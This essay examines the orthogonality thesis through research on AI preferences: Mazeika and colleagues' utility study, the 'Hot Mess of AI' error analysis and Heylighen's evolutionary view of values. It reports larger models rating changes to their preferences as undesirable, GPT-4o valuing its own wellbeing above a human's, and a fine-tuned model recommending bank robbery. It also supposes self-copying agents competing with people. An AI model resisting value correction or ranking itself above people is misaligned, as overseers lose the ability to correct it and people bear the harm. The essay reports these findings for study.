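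More coherent preferences wouldn't be evidence for or against the orthogonality thesis, because coherence concerns only the form of a goal. A more relevant finding is that models' utilities became more similar as the models became more capable. This looks like the correlation between intelligence and goals that the thesis allows but doesn't predict. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models agree because they learned from much the same text. If so, the agreement isn't evidence of a link between intelligence and goals. Researchers could test this explanation by training equally capable models on very different documents.

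The models also did not converge on values that most people would call wise. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues also retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. This reduced its political bias, including in situations that weren't part of the training, so a capable model's stated preferences can change while its general design stays the same.

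Larger models also rated having their preferences reversed as undesirable, especially when those preferences were strong. This resembles Gandhi's refusal of the pill, but Mazeika and colleagues caution that it does not show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

### Systematic errors or a hot mess?

A model with an unintended goal should go wrong in a consistent direction. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether models fail this way or take actions that serve no goal. They gave models the same task many times and split the error into bias, which stays the same across attempts, and variance, which changes between them.

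Suppose three machines each have to pour 100 ml of water, and each tries four times.

| Machine | Amounts poured (ml) | Bias squared | Variance | Share of error from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 110, 110, 110, 110 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| Second | 90, 110, 90, 110 | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| Third | 100, 120, 100, 120 | 100 | 100 | 50% |

The first machine behaves as if its target were 110 ml, while the second behaves as if its target were the right amount but misses it. Hägele and colleagues call the quantity in the last column error-incoherence.

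Researchers found that in all the tasks and leading models they measured, failures became more incoherent the longer a model spent reasoning and acting. Larger models were more incoherent in some experiments and less so in others. The researchers conclude that increasing model size alone is unlikely to remove this incoherence.

This can be consistent with the orderly preferences that Mazeika and colleagues found, because choosing between A and B takes one step, while a long task gives a model many chances to go wrong. Similarly, a person can know exactly which job they want and still be disorganized in applying for it.

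Error-incoherence is also only the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the model becomes more reliable. If total error falls from 200 to 20 while the share from variance rises from 50% to 90%, variance falls from 100 to 18 and bias from 100 to 2. And a consistent error needn't come from a goal, since a kitchen scale that always reads ten grams too high is biased but has no goal.

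The results weaken one common forecast, that models will automatically come to pursue some goal single-mindedly as they grow. They don't affect the orthogonality thesis, because a paperclip maximiser that acted erratically would still want paperclips. If every capable system remained incoherent on long tasks however people built it, the strong form of the thesis would be doubtful, but so would the hope of building a machine that reliably pursued a good goal.

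### Intelligence that comes with values

Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel thinks it is a mistake to treat a mind's intelligence as detached from its goals. His argument in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* starts with organisms. An animal can avoid a poisonous berry without first being poisoned, because evolution gave it a sense of taste that rejects bitter food. Evolution gave it thousands of other mechanisms, including pain, fear and curiosity, which mark what matters to the animal and so shape what it notices and learns.

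He then argues that any intelligence needs something similar. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns faces 30^60, or about 4 × 10^88, sequences of moves. No computer could examine them all, and the real world offers far more possibilities than chess. This is a version of the frame problem, the difficulty of working out what is relevant without first considering everything. In his argument, values solve this problem by filtering out all but the few possibilities worth thinking about.

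According to Heylighen, language models get their filters from human writing. When a model continues the sentence "Killing innocent people is", it goes straight to endings like "morally wrong", because people write those, without listing and rating every possible ending. If asked to design a paperclip factory, it would never propose human flesh as a raw material. Heylighen concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models. He adds that a machine forced to judge everything by the number of paperclips would lose these filters and have too many possibilities to consider.

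He is right that an intelligent agent can't consider everything, but the filters it uses don't have to be human values. Chess programs play well without examining 10^88 sequences by using shortcuts that involve no concern for anyone's welfare. A paperclip machine could learn which kinds of action tend to produce more paperclips. It could even learn from human writing what people find relevant without coming to share their values.

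The frame problem applies to good goals as well as bad ones. Heylighen points out that nobody could list every obstacle to making paperclips, from termites to sunspots. The same is true of curing malaria, yet people make progress against it by dealing with the obstacles they expect or run into.

Emergent misalignment is awkward for his account of language models. They may well give decent answers by default, as he says, but human writing also contains villains. A model trained on that writing recommended robbing a bank after further training on a few thousand pieces of bad advice. Its knowledge and values both came from human text, but the further training changed its values much more than its knowledge. However, the bad habits appeared together, which fits his view that values are woven into what a model learns. The character that emerged was also a familiar human type rather than something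 as alien as a paperclip maximiser.

His claim that a mind with one overriding goal would be less creative and adaptable is a more serious challenge, because if it were true of every such mind, the strong form of the thesis would be false. He supports it by describing how organisms and language models work. Both have many competing values, so a mind produced in either way will probably have many too. But like the defenders of thick intelligence, he would have to name a problem that a single goal would make harder to solve before he could extend the claim to every mind. A machine whose only final goal is to make paperclips can still have thousands of instrumental goals, which could compete for its attention much as hunger and fear compete for ours.

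Heylighen makes an exception for AI agents that can copy themselves. He thinks that if the copies varied and the ones that spread best survived, they could evolve values of their own and compete with people for electricity. Such agents would be intelligent, and their values would be closely tied to their knowledge, but those values would not be the values of the people whose writing the agents had learned from.
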